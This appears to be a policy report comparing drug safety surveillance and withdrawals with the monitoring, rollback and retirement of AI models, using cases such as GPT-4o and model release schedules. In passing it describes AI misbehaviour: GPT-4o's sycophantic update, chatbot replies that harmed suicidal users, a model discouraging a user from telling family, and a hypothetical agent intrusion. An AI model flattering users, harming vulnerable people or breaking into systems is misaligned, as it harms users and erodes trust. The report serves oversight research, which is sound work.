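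The same calculation gives no reason to think the chatbot is safe. If the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, about 5,400 more people would die each year, and the few cases in the public databases could not reveal the increase. The expected number is also uncertain because chatbot users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. A 10% error in the background rate would change the expected number by nearly 11,000 deaths a year. A regulator would do better to compare users with similar people who do not use the chatbot, but this would require linking accounts to death records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

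A detailed report can still be strong evidence. If a transcript shows a model discouraging a suicidal user from telling their family, investigators can judge the reply without statistics. They can also rerun the conversation to see how often the model gives such replies. Expected counts matter less for harms that rarely happen without AI. Almost no company would expect an AI agent to break into its servers, so one well-documented break-in is enough to justify an investigation.

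For more common harms, investigators need to know how much people use a product as well as how many cases there are. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded inadequately or harmfully in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses grew by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Investigators who had only the count could conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, even though each conversation had probably become safer.

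These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's published figures and on the assumption that other chatbots perform about as well. They also treat all users alike, although many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, some of whom used companion apps. Allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while the rate of harm had fallen, and a 32% chance that the data supported no clear conclusion.

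Providers could replace most of this guesswork with counts. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask each provider how many users it has and for the volume of use by industry and region. Companies may consider these figures commercially sensitive, but a regulator could collect them in confidence and publish only the rates of harm.

### What a usable report needs

An AI report needs a little more than the four items that make a drug report valid, because the product changes often and the same model has many uses. The minimum would be these eight fields:

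| Field | Why analysts need it | Who can best supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version, including the system prompt and safeguards | To separate a faulty version from sound ones | The provider |
| Date and time of the event | To identify the version and separate events before and after publicity | The person reporting |
| What happened and how it ended, in standard terms | To count the same harm in the same way | The person reporting; the agency codes it |
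| What the model was doing, and with which tools | To compare similar uses | The person reporting or the application's developer |
| The conversation or activity log | To judge and rerun the model's behaviour | The user or the provider |
| Other possible causes, such as illness or human error | To avoid blaming the model for unrelated harm | The person reporting; an assessor checks |
| Age group and country of the person harmed | To calculate an expected count | The person reporting |
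| The reporter's role, and a case number | To find duplicates and reports from lawsuits | The person reporting; the agency adds the number |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a draft form with many of these items. The form has separate fields for the system's intended and actual use, so investigators could see when someone had used a general chatbot as a doctor or therapist. It also has fields for the model's name, version and release date.

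A long form would discourage people from reporting, and Matias and Zhang want reporting to take less effort. A button inside the chatbot could solve much of this problem. The user would describe what happened and agree to share the conversation, and the provider's software would add the time, version and settings. An agency would still need a short public form that accepts "unknown" as the name of the model, for people harmed by a system they do not use, such as the victim of a faked video call.

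The agency would also need each provider to report how many people used each version every week and for what, because users can't supply that information. For open models, nobody has it, but the person who downloaded the model can usually name the exact version.

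## Case histories of late, mistaken and reversed withdrawals

Even a complete report has little effect until someone with the power to act on it does so, and drug regulators and companies have often acted late. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that regulators or companies withdrew between 1953 and 2013 over suspected reactions. The median gap between the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but for a quarter of them the gap was eight years or more.

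Faster reporting has not reliably led to faster decisions. Doctors now publish the first report of a reaction sooner after a drug's launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that the time from that report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened for drugs launched since 1960. The time from launch to withdrawal looks shorter for newer drugs partly because a drug launched in 2003 could enter the data only if it was withdrawn within ten years.

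The evidence behind the decisions was usually weak. For 71% of the drugs, case reports were the best evidence available before the first withdrawal. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported the withdrawal of only 7%. The share withdrawn on the basis of case reports has fallen from 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of the 26 launched between 2000 and 2008.

An earlier study by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), found 95 withdrawn drugs linked to deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. The average delay was 13 years when the deaths came from overdose, compared with four when patients had taken a normal dose. Only 12 drugs were in the overdose group, but the difference suggests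 that regulators act more slowly when they can blame how people use a product.

Countries also disagreed about the same drug. Of the 462 medicines, 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. African countries withdrew the fewest. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that some governments still list as essential after others have banned them. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, and Sweden allowed it back in 1995 but withdrew it again in 1999. Other countries kept it on sale throughout with a changed label. Some of these differences are reasonable, since a reaction can be more common in one population than another, and a poor country may have no affordable substitute.

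### Who can reopen the decision

In the European Union, a national regulator, the European Commission or a drug's maker can ask the EMA to reassess the drug's benefits and risks. The agency's safety committee reviews the evidence, and the outcome binds every member state, as it does after a joint assessment of periodic reports. A country that thinks the danger is urgent can suspend the drug within its borders during the review. The grounds for removing a drug include harm, lack of efficacy, and risks that outweigh the benefits.

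Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw a drug's approval because of new evidence, it must offer the company a hearing, and the process can take a long time. In December 2010 the agency proposed to end its approval of the cancer drug bevacizumab for breast cancer, and its commissioner made the final decision in November 2011. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but secretaries have almost never done so. The well-known case is the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The FDA usually asks the company to withdraw the drug, and the company usually agrees. Until a 2007 law, the FDA also could not order a new safety warning on a label and had to negotiate the wording.

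Regulators have many options short of withdrawal, and Onakpoya and colleagues list the main ones. A regulator can add the reaction to the label, or add a warning or a contraindication, which tells doctors which patients must not have the drug. It can make the company write to doctors, change its precautions or extend a safety study. The FDA can also require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. Suspending or revoking the licence comes last, though regulators can take several steps at once. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, a third of that agency's alerts led to restrictions on use, and roughly 5% to 7% of drugs with alerts were withdrawn.

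### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

The American company Merck sold rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, as a painkiller for arthritis that would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck had already begun a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, rofecoxib relieved the arthritis as well as naproxen did and roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports heart attack rates of 0.5% with rofecoxib and 0.1% with naproxen, and says the results were submitted to the FDA in June 2000.

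The trial had no placebo group, so the difference had two possible explanations. Rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them, as aspirin does. Merck's researchers favoured the second. Later evidence lets a reader check how much it could explain. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled 11 observational studies and found that people taking naproxen had 0.86 times the usual risk of a heart attack. Next to naproxen, a painkiller with no effect on the heart would therefore seem to carry

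1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16

times the risk. The ratio in VIGOR was about five.

In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart risks, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Scientists urged the agency to request further safety trials, but it did not. The label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the VIGOR trial results.

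The decisive evidence against rofecoxib came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had started to see whether the drug would stop bowel polyps from coming back. The 2,600 participants, who had all had polyps, took rofecoxib or a placebo. Karha and Topol note that the trial excluded anyone with a history of heart disease. Patients on rofecoxib still had almost twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on the placebo, or 16 extra for every 1,000 patients treated for up to three years. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

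*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* multiplies those two numbers to get a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. That estimate is too high unless most of the 80 million took the drug for as long as the trial's patients did, but many people take painkillers for only a few weeks.

Researchers and Merck have argued ever since about when the evidence was sufficient. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* pooled 18 randomised trials. By the end of 2000, these had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The paper concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. A later analysis used only Merck's placebo-controlled trials, and HealthDay reported that the excess risk was statistically significant by June 2001.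 Its researchers had all worked as consultants for people suing Merck.

In The Irish Times' *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, Merck argued that its own analyses, which it updated regularly and discussed with regulators, showed no excess risk over placebo until APPROVe. It also objected that its critics had counted events long after patients stopped taking the drug. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* supports Merck insofar as no trial large enough to settle the matter had reported before 2004. Merck also has a statistical point in its favour, since anyone who recalculates a result after every new trial, looking for the first date on which it became significant, will sometimes find one by chance.

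Still, the evidence at the end of 2000 was easily strong enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure heart attacks. It is harder to say whether it justified withdrawal, because some patients prone to bleeding ulcers had good reason to want the drug. Merck meanwhile advertised Vioxx to the public on television. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, argued that a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to consumers could prevent a similar disaster. Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, said on Merck's behalf that its marketing had given balanced information about benefits and risks.

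### Benfluorex, 1976 to 2009

The French company Servier sold benfluorex from 1976 under the name Mediator, mainly for overweight people with diabetes, though many doctors prescribed it simply for weight loss. The body converts part of the drug into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. Companies withdrew those two drugs in 1997, after American doctors linked them to damaged heart valves.

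Servier withdrew benfluorex from the Swiss market in 1998 and from the Spanish and Italian markets over the following years. It gave commercial reasons, so regulators elsewhere received no formal notice of a safety problem. A French doctor reported a case of heart valve disease in 1999, but the drug stayed on sale in France for another ten years.

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, collected cases and, with her colleagues, compared 27 patients who had unexplained valve disease with 54 similar patients whose valve disease had a known cause. Nineteen of the 27 had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54. Researchers at the French national health insurer then searched the records of about a million people with diabetes and found that those who took benfluorex went into hospital with leaking valves about three times as often as those who did not. The French regulator suspended sales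 in November 2009, 12 years after the related drugs were withdrawn, and the EMA recommended withdrawal across the EU the next month. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the regulator for failing to act.

In 2012 the EU adopted a rule that addresses part of this failure. A company that stops selling a medicine anywhere in the EU must now tell regulators why and state whether safety was one of the reasons.

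### Bendectin, 1956 to 1983, and back in 2013

American women began taking Bendectin for morning sickness in 1956. In the late 1970s, parents of children with birth defects began to sue its maker, Merrell Dow, claiming that the drug had caused the defects. The claim was easy to believe because people still remembered thalidomide. Merrell Dow stopped production in 1983, citing the cost of lawsuits and insurance, although the FDA had not asked it to stop.

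Later studies did not support the parents' claim. In 1994, epidemiologists pooled 27 studies and found that women who had taken the drug early in pregnancy had 0.95 times the usual risk of having a child with a malformation (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). The rates of the birth defects named in the lawsuits did not fall after the 1983 withdrawal, while American hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy roughly doubled. Canadian women could buy an equivalent drug throughout. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013, 30 years after the withdrawal.

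The withdrawal of Bendectin is unusually easy to recognise as a mistake because millions of women had taken the drug and researchers kept studying it for the court cases. Most withdrawn drugs leave much less evidence. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions described in medical journals in 1997, which found that researchers had never examined 52 of them further. Mistaken withdrawals of less widely used drugs could easily have gone unnoticed.

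### Natalizumab, 2004 to 2006

In November 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis, which cut relapses by about two-thirds compared with a placebo. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, learned that two patients who had taken it with another drug had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. The companies stopped sales on 28 February 2005.

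The companies then had doctors check the more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. The doctors found no cases beyond the three already known, one of which a review of an earlier death had identified. The researchers put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment, with a range from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. Patients asked for the drug back at a public hearing in March 2006, and the FDA allowed it to return that June.

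When natalizumab returned to the market, doctors could prescribe it only on its own and only after enrolling in a programme that also registered patients and infusion clinics. Before every dose, a nurse checked for early symptoms of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection. A blood test introduced years later identified patients with antibodies to the virus that causes PML. The risk is about 1 in 10,000 for people without the antibodies, and about 1 in 100 for those with them who have taken immune-suppressing drugs and used natalizumab for more than two years. The restrictions reduced the danger, but hundreds of patients have developed PML since the drug returned.

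Natalizumab was a good candidate for this approach. PML is very rare in people with normal immune systems, so three cases were enough to implicate the drug. The companies also knew which trial participants had taken it and could examine them all. A company investigating heart attacks among 80 million users of a painkiller has neither advantage.

### Why the decisions came late

Commercial interest contributed to most of these delays. Merck had a profitable drug and preferred the explanation that protected it. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) traces such failures to the design of trials, the results companies hide, how much regulators publish and how regulators are organised. Onakpoya and colleagues describe a worm drug, dithiazanine iodide, for which only two of eight deaths were reported in the medical literature. The other six appeared in a company brochure. Editors later discovered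 from a computer disk that someone had removed some data on heart problems from the VIGOR manuscript two days before submission.

Companies can also withdraw useful products for commercial reasons, as Bendectin's maker did when it faced large legal costs and had little to gain from defending the drug.

Naproxen was a fair comparator for testing stomach damage but a poor one for testing heart risk, and because Merck left out a placebo group, the heart risk stayed in doubt for four years. Countries also judged drugs separately, as with benfluorex. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone over fatal liver damage, while the FDA relied on a label that asked for more liver tests. American sales continued until 2000, more than two years after British sales stopped.

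Case histories can reveal these causes, but not how often each one operates or how quickly regulators should act. Writers choose famous cases because the outcome is known. Nobody compiles a comparable list of drugs that drew alarming reports, were left alone by regulators and proved harmless, such as the diabetes drugs wrongly suspected of damaging kidneys. A rule of withdrawing every drug after its first few deaths would have ended sales of rofecoxib sooner, but would also have removed natalizumab permanently.

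### GPT-4o: one rollback and two removals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. During that time the company repeatedly changed the model under the same name, including an April 2025 update that made its responses flattering and prompted complaints on social media.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout of a model update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

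OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together the changes weakened an existing training signal that had limited flattery, much as two drugs that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination.

The pre-release tests missed the sycophancy for reasons that drug assessors would recognise. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, and its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. But it measured their approval partly with the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so the test was bound to count flattery as a benefit. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off,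 but OpenAI released it because the measurements were good, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look favourable.

Commercial pressure may have played a part. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Longer testing might still have missed the problem, because the company had no test for it.

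Five days is far quicker than any drug withdrawal described above. OpenAI controlled every copy in use, had a working earlier version to restore, and needed nobody's permission. Harms that built up slowly took longer to prompt a decision. By February 2026, according to The Decoder, doctors had linked GPT-4o to delusions in some users, and a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

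OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for its own reasons. It withdrew the model without notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised within days to bring the model back. By 12 August every paying user had it again, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #keep4o campaign, which protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around the model's habits and compared its loss to losing a trusted colleague. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to it. The sample includes only people who cared enough to post, so the findings can't be generalised to all GPT-4o users.

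The second removal was final, at least in ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the last published count, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. To Vima, republishing a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that officials gave a further reason in internal meetings, saying they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

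The maker of the antidepressant nefazodone said it had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons, as OpenAI publicly did with GPT-4o, but European regulators withdrew nefazodone because of liver damage. Onakpoya and colleagues left 75 products out of their larger review because the documented reason for withdrawal was commercial, and OpenAI's explanation would have required them to leave out GPT-4o too. No rule like the EU's 2012 one required OpenAI to say whether safety was part of its decision. Such a disclosure would have given other companies with similarly warm and agreeable models a clearer warning.

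After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use dated versions of it through the company's API. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version to shut down on 23 October 2026 and the last two on 14 January 2027, 11 months after the model's removal from ChatGPT.

### Restricting a product with thousands of uses

Drug regulators weigh benefit against risk separately for each approved use, so bevacizumab could lose its approval for one cancer and keep it for others. GPT-4o had no list of approved uses, and the same model wrote code, drafted novels and talked to people in despair. Anthropic avoids this problem in its risk reports by making one judgement for the whole company. A single judgement on an individual model would be nearly meaningless, because the people who benefit from it and the people it harms may be using it for entirely different things.

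A provider that judges each main use separately should compare the model with its replacement, since almost nobody would be left without an AI model. Withdrawal therefore does less harm to users. A novelist who loses GPT-4o still has GPT-5, while many women who lost Bendectin had nothing as good. But the replacement has been used less and has its own unknown harms, so moving hundreds of millions of people to it on the same day resembles switching every patient to a newly approved drug.

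Users' protests are difficult to weigh. The patients who wanted natalizumab back could point to trials that had measured its benefit. GPT-4o's supporters could describe what they had lost, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had tested their claims about the newer models. The paper also mentions one researcher's view that the attachment is itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. That argument needs care, because a provider could use it to dismiss any complaint. Providers should consult users who depend on a model for work separately from those who depend on it for companionship, because their situations differ.

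Between them, OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o included most of the restrictions that drug regulators use.

| Restriction | Example from medicine | What OpenAI did with GPT-4o | Weakness for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user | Natalizumab only for registered patients | Access only for paying users from August 2025 | Payment is unrelated to a user's risk |
| By use | Bevacizumab no longer approved for breast cancer | Some sensitive or emotional conversations switched to another model from September 2025 | Software has to recognise the conversation, and users may resent the switch |
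| By supplier | Natalizumab only from registered clinics | Only developers had access after February 2026 | A developer can build another companion chatbot |
| Complete withdrawal | Rofecoxib in 2004 | Last versions end in January 2027 | Every use ends, including harmless ones |

Restricting a model by use seems the most promising option, because it targets the harm without affecting the novelist. It is also the hardest to do without people noticing. Wu reports that the switching happened whichever model the user had chosen, and that it became one of the campaign's grievances. Patients taking natalizumab, by contrast, knew the conditions and agreed to them. OpenAI could have offered a similar arrangement, such as access to GPT-4o for adults who agreed to have distressing conversations sent to another model.

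OpenAI can apply such restrictions only because it runs the model on its own computers. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported from China that in October 2026 a supporter of GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods. Publishing the weights would answer the campaigners' main complaint and let researchers rerun old conversations on the exact version involved.

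Releasing a faulty model's weights would also be irreversible. A drug company can recall its tablets from pharmacies, and any tablets patients still have eventually run out or expire. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them without limit and run them for years. The provider can take down its own copy, ask hosting sites to do the same, publish a corrected version and warn the developers it knows about, but this does not change the copies people already have. Someone who prefers the faulty version has no reason to replace it. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute similarly concluded that OpenAI could not have rolled back its April 2025 update if GPT-4o had been an open model.

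Before publishing weights, a provider therefore needs most of the evidence that a drug regulator can wait to collect until after approval. It could get some of this evidence by first offering the model only through its own service for several months and looking for harms there. But monitoring that service would not show what happens after people download the model and remove its safeguards or retrain it.

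## Reporting intervals for products that change every few weeks

Regulators can leave years between reviews of an old medicine because the tablets do not change, but AI models do. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with five other flagship models in between. According to the dates in OpenAI's *Changelog*, a new one came out every 65 days on average, and GPT-5.1 had a successor after four weeks. The first periodic safety report on a new drug traditionally covers six months, but each of the six models before GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest for at most 14 weeks.

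### How long a model lasts

A company can keep offering an old model after releasing a new one, so the removal date matters too. The table gives 12 examples from companies' release notes and retirement schedules. An API is the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model.

| Model and service | Released | Removed or replaced | Weeks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, API | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 |
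| Gemini 4 Argon, API | October 2026 | December 2026 (planned) | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, API | November 2025 | March 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1, ChatGPT | November 2025 | March 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, API | May 2026 | October 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ChatGPT | July 2026 | December 2026 (planned) | 24 |
| GPT-5.2, ChatGPT | December 2025 | June 2026 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, API | August 2025 | August 2026 | 52 |
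| Claude Sonnet 4.5, API | September 2025 | November 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-5, API | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 70 |
| GPT-5.1, API | November 2025 | April 2027 (planned) | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, API | June 2025 | December 2026 | 76 |

A drug company has 70 days after a six-month reporting period ends to submit its report, so the regulator receives it about 36 weeks after the product's release. Seven of the 12 models were retired by that age, or will be. The other five lasted a year or more, long enough for at least one report.

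A model can remain available to developers long after it leaves a consumer product. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT after 17 weeks, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, but developers will have had it for 72 weeks. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster removal. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its *Model deprecations*.

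Google replaces its models fastest. It made four Gemini 4 models generally available between 13 October and 18 November 2026, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a similar run that summer. Argon reached consumers in the Gemini app on 13 October (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026), and Neon replaced it there about five weeks later (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). Developers' requests for Argon will start going to Carbon on 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

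Anthropic's rule for its own Risk Reports requires them to cover every model the public can use on the coverage date, so it can miss models that are available for such a short time. Anthropic's models usually last at least a year, so each will be in service on at least one coverage date. But if a provider reports every six months, a model that lasts nine weeks has about a one in three chance of being in service on a coverage date. If the provider reports every three months, the chance is about 70%. A drug report avoids this problem because it covers the whole interval, including the use of products that have since left the market.

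Even for long-lived models, the first report can come months after release. Anthropic's schedule lists the earliest date it may retire each model, which appears to be one year after release. If so, the company has released new models on six dates since 15 July, the coverage date of its August report. If the next report comes out in mid-February 2027, the latest date the policy allows, it will be the first to cover Claude Opus 5, almost seven months after that model's release. A system card may assess some of the same risks sooner.

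A product's name does not always identify the model in use. Since 8 October, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a developer who reported a fault in "3.7" in November was describing 3.8. Google also redirected preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. OpenAI put five successive snapshots behind the single name "chat-latest" between May and October 2026. According to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), when OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.5. One conversation can therefore contain replies from two models.

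### How many reports a harm would produce

A short life leaves less time for reports to accumulate, but a large number of users can make up for it. The expected number of reports is

reports per week = weekly users × weekly risk to each user × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot harms one user in a million each week, and people report 6% of the cases, the median rate implied by Hazell and Shakir's review of drug studies. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the chatbot would harm 1,200 people a week and the agency would receive about 72 reports.

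| Weekly users | Cases a week | Reports a week | Average wait for three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 72 | 7 hours |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.6 | 5 weeks |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.06 | 50 weeks |

In Europe, a newer medicine needs at least three reports to be flagged. For a model with a million users, the third report would take almost a year on average to arrive, and most of the models in the first table would be gone by then. A model that lasts nine weeks needs about 5.6 million weekly users to receive three reports on average, and about 12 million for a 95% chance of receiving at least three.

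A widely used product can therefore include a model with too few users to monitor through reports. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* estimated that roughly 800,000 people still relied on GPT-4o before its removal. At the same risk and the same share of cases reported, collecting three reports about it would have taken more than a year.

The share of AI harms that people report may be well below 6%. If they reported only one in a thousand, the largest service would still produce three reports in two and a half weeks. But someone would have to recognise that all three describe the same harm, and the reports would have to name the right model.

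The calculation also assumes that the harm happens soon after use. Suppose some people become dependent on a chatbot after six months of regular conversation. At OpenAI's pace, they would have used about three flagship models by then, and any report would probably name only the latest. Williams and Scurrell argue that tests before release cannot detect such harm at all, and cite a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. To find slow harms, investigators would have to follow users across several versions.

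Counting reports is the wrong way to monitor for a rare catastrophe. After 26 weeks without a catastrophe, the weekly chance of one could still be as high as about 11%, by similar reasoning to the rule of three, and the first report would come after the damage. Regulators would need evidence from near misses and deliberate tests.

Even a large number of cases is hard to detect when the harm is already common. If the 1,200 weekly cases were suicides, they would be mixed in with the roughly 2,080 already expected among that many users.

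### A medicine that changes every year

Drug regulators already supervise one product that changes on a schedule, the seasonal flu vaccine. Influenza viruses mutate, so the WHO recommends vaccine strains each February for the northern winter and each September for the southern one. Manufacturers put the new strains through their existing production process. In the United States they then file a supplement to the existing licence, with laboratory data and normally no new clinical trial. Until about a decade ago, the European Union required a small trial each year, in at least 50 younger adults and 50 older ones. It now asks manufacturers for closer safety surveillance at the start of each season instead.

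This arrangement assumes that a familiar process gives predictable results, but it did not in Australia in 2010, when the manufacturer CSL had changed all three strains in its flu vaccine, Fluvax. Vaccination began in March. Western Australia offered free flu vaccine to young children, and within weeks doctors there were treating some of the vaccinated children for febrile seizures, which are convulsions triggered by fever. On 23 April Australia's chief medical officer suspended seasonal flu vaccination for young children nationwide.

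Later studies put the risk at several seizures for every 1,000 doses of Fluvax, compared with fewer than one normally. Other makers' vaccines contained the same three strains but did not cause the problem, and young children could have those again from the end of July. CSL's researchers eventually concluded that their process, though unchanged, had broken up the new strains less completely than earlier ones, leaving fragments that provoked high fevers.

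A trial of the old European size would probably not have prevented this. At a rate of five seizures per 1,000 children, there would have been a 61% chance that none of the 100 children in the trial had one, though the trial might have shown an unusual number of fevers. The southern season did serve as a warning for the north. In August 2010, before the northern winter began, American vaccine advisers recommended against giving CSL's product to children under nine.

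AI providers could create a similar warning by releasing a version in one region first, but only if they waited for the results, and Google's schedule that autumn left little time for that. Providers could more easily copy AusVaxSafety, a system Australia built a few years later. It texts people a few days after vaccination to ask whether they or their child had a reaction. Because it contacts everyone who took part, it can calculate the rate of reactions. A provider could send a short survey to a random sample of users after each update.

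### Testing the data every week

American researchers check flu vaccines for safety problems during the season, using a method called rapid-cycle analysis. They work through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and health-care organisations that hold their members' vaccination and medical records. Before the season, the researchers choose a short list of possible harms. Each week they count the cases that followed vaccination and compare the total with the number expected from earlier seasons or from the same patients at other times.

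Repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm if researchers run it once, but about a one in four chance of at least one if they run it 20 times as the data accumulate. A sequential test corrects for the repeated checks.

The Datalink has used the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues designed for vaccine surveillance. At each look, the test finds the increase in risk that best fits the data. It then calculates how much more probable the observed count is with that increase than with no increase at all, and takes the logarithm of that ratio (LLR). If researchers expected μ cases by now and have observed c, and c is larger than μ, then

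LLR = c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ)

If c is no larger than μ, the LLR is zero. Researchers raise an alarm the first time the LLR reaches a limit they set before the season. They choose the limit so that the chance of any false alarm over all the looks is 5%. If they plan to stop once the expected number of cases reaches 20, the limit is about 3.6.

Suppose they expected four seizures by this week. If they have observed ten, the LLR is 10 × ln(2.5) − 6, or about 3.2, and they keep watching. If they have observed 11, it is about 4.1, and they raise the alarm. A single ordinary test would have raised the alarm at nine, so being able to check every week means waiting for two more cases.

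In the winter after the Australian suspension, the Datalink detected an excess of febrile seizures among American toddlers on the day of flu vaccination and the day after. The follow-up study found the highest risk at 16 months of age, with about 12 extra seizures per 100,000 doses after the flu vaccine alone and about 45 when children also received a pneumococcal vaccine at the same visit. The higher figure was roughly a tenth of the Fluvax risk. Officials continued to recommend both vaccines because febrile seizures rarely cause lasting damage and the diseases the vaccines prevent can kill.

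An AI provider could apply the same test to its logs. Suppose the previous version gave a certain dangerous reply in one conversation in 250,000. If the new version were no worse, the provider would expect four such replies in a million conversations, and 11 would trigger the alarm. If all 1.2 billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, a million conversations would take less than ten minutes. The test would still depend on software that recognises the dangerous replies, and it would miss any fault that nobody had thought to measure, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

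### Changes agreed in advance

Flu vaccines change on a timetable that regulators know, and American law offers something similar for medical software. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit authority to approve a device together with a plan for changing it, called a predetermined change control plan. The agency reissued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

The plan has three parts. It describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. It sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

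The plan for software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, for example, might let the maker retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one in a set of test images kept out of training, and does not get worse for any age group. If an update fails either condition, hospitals keep the old version.

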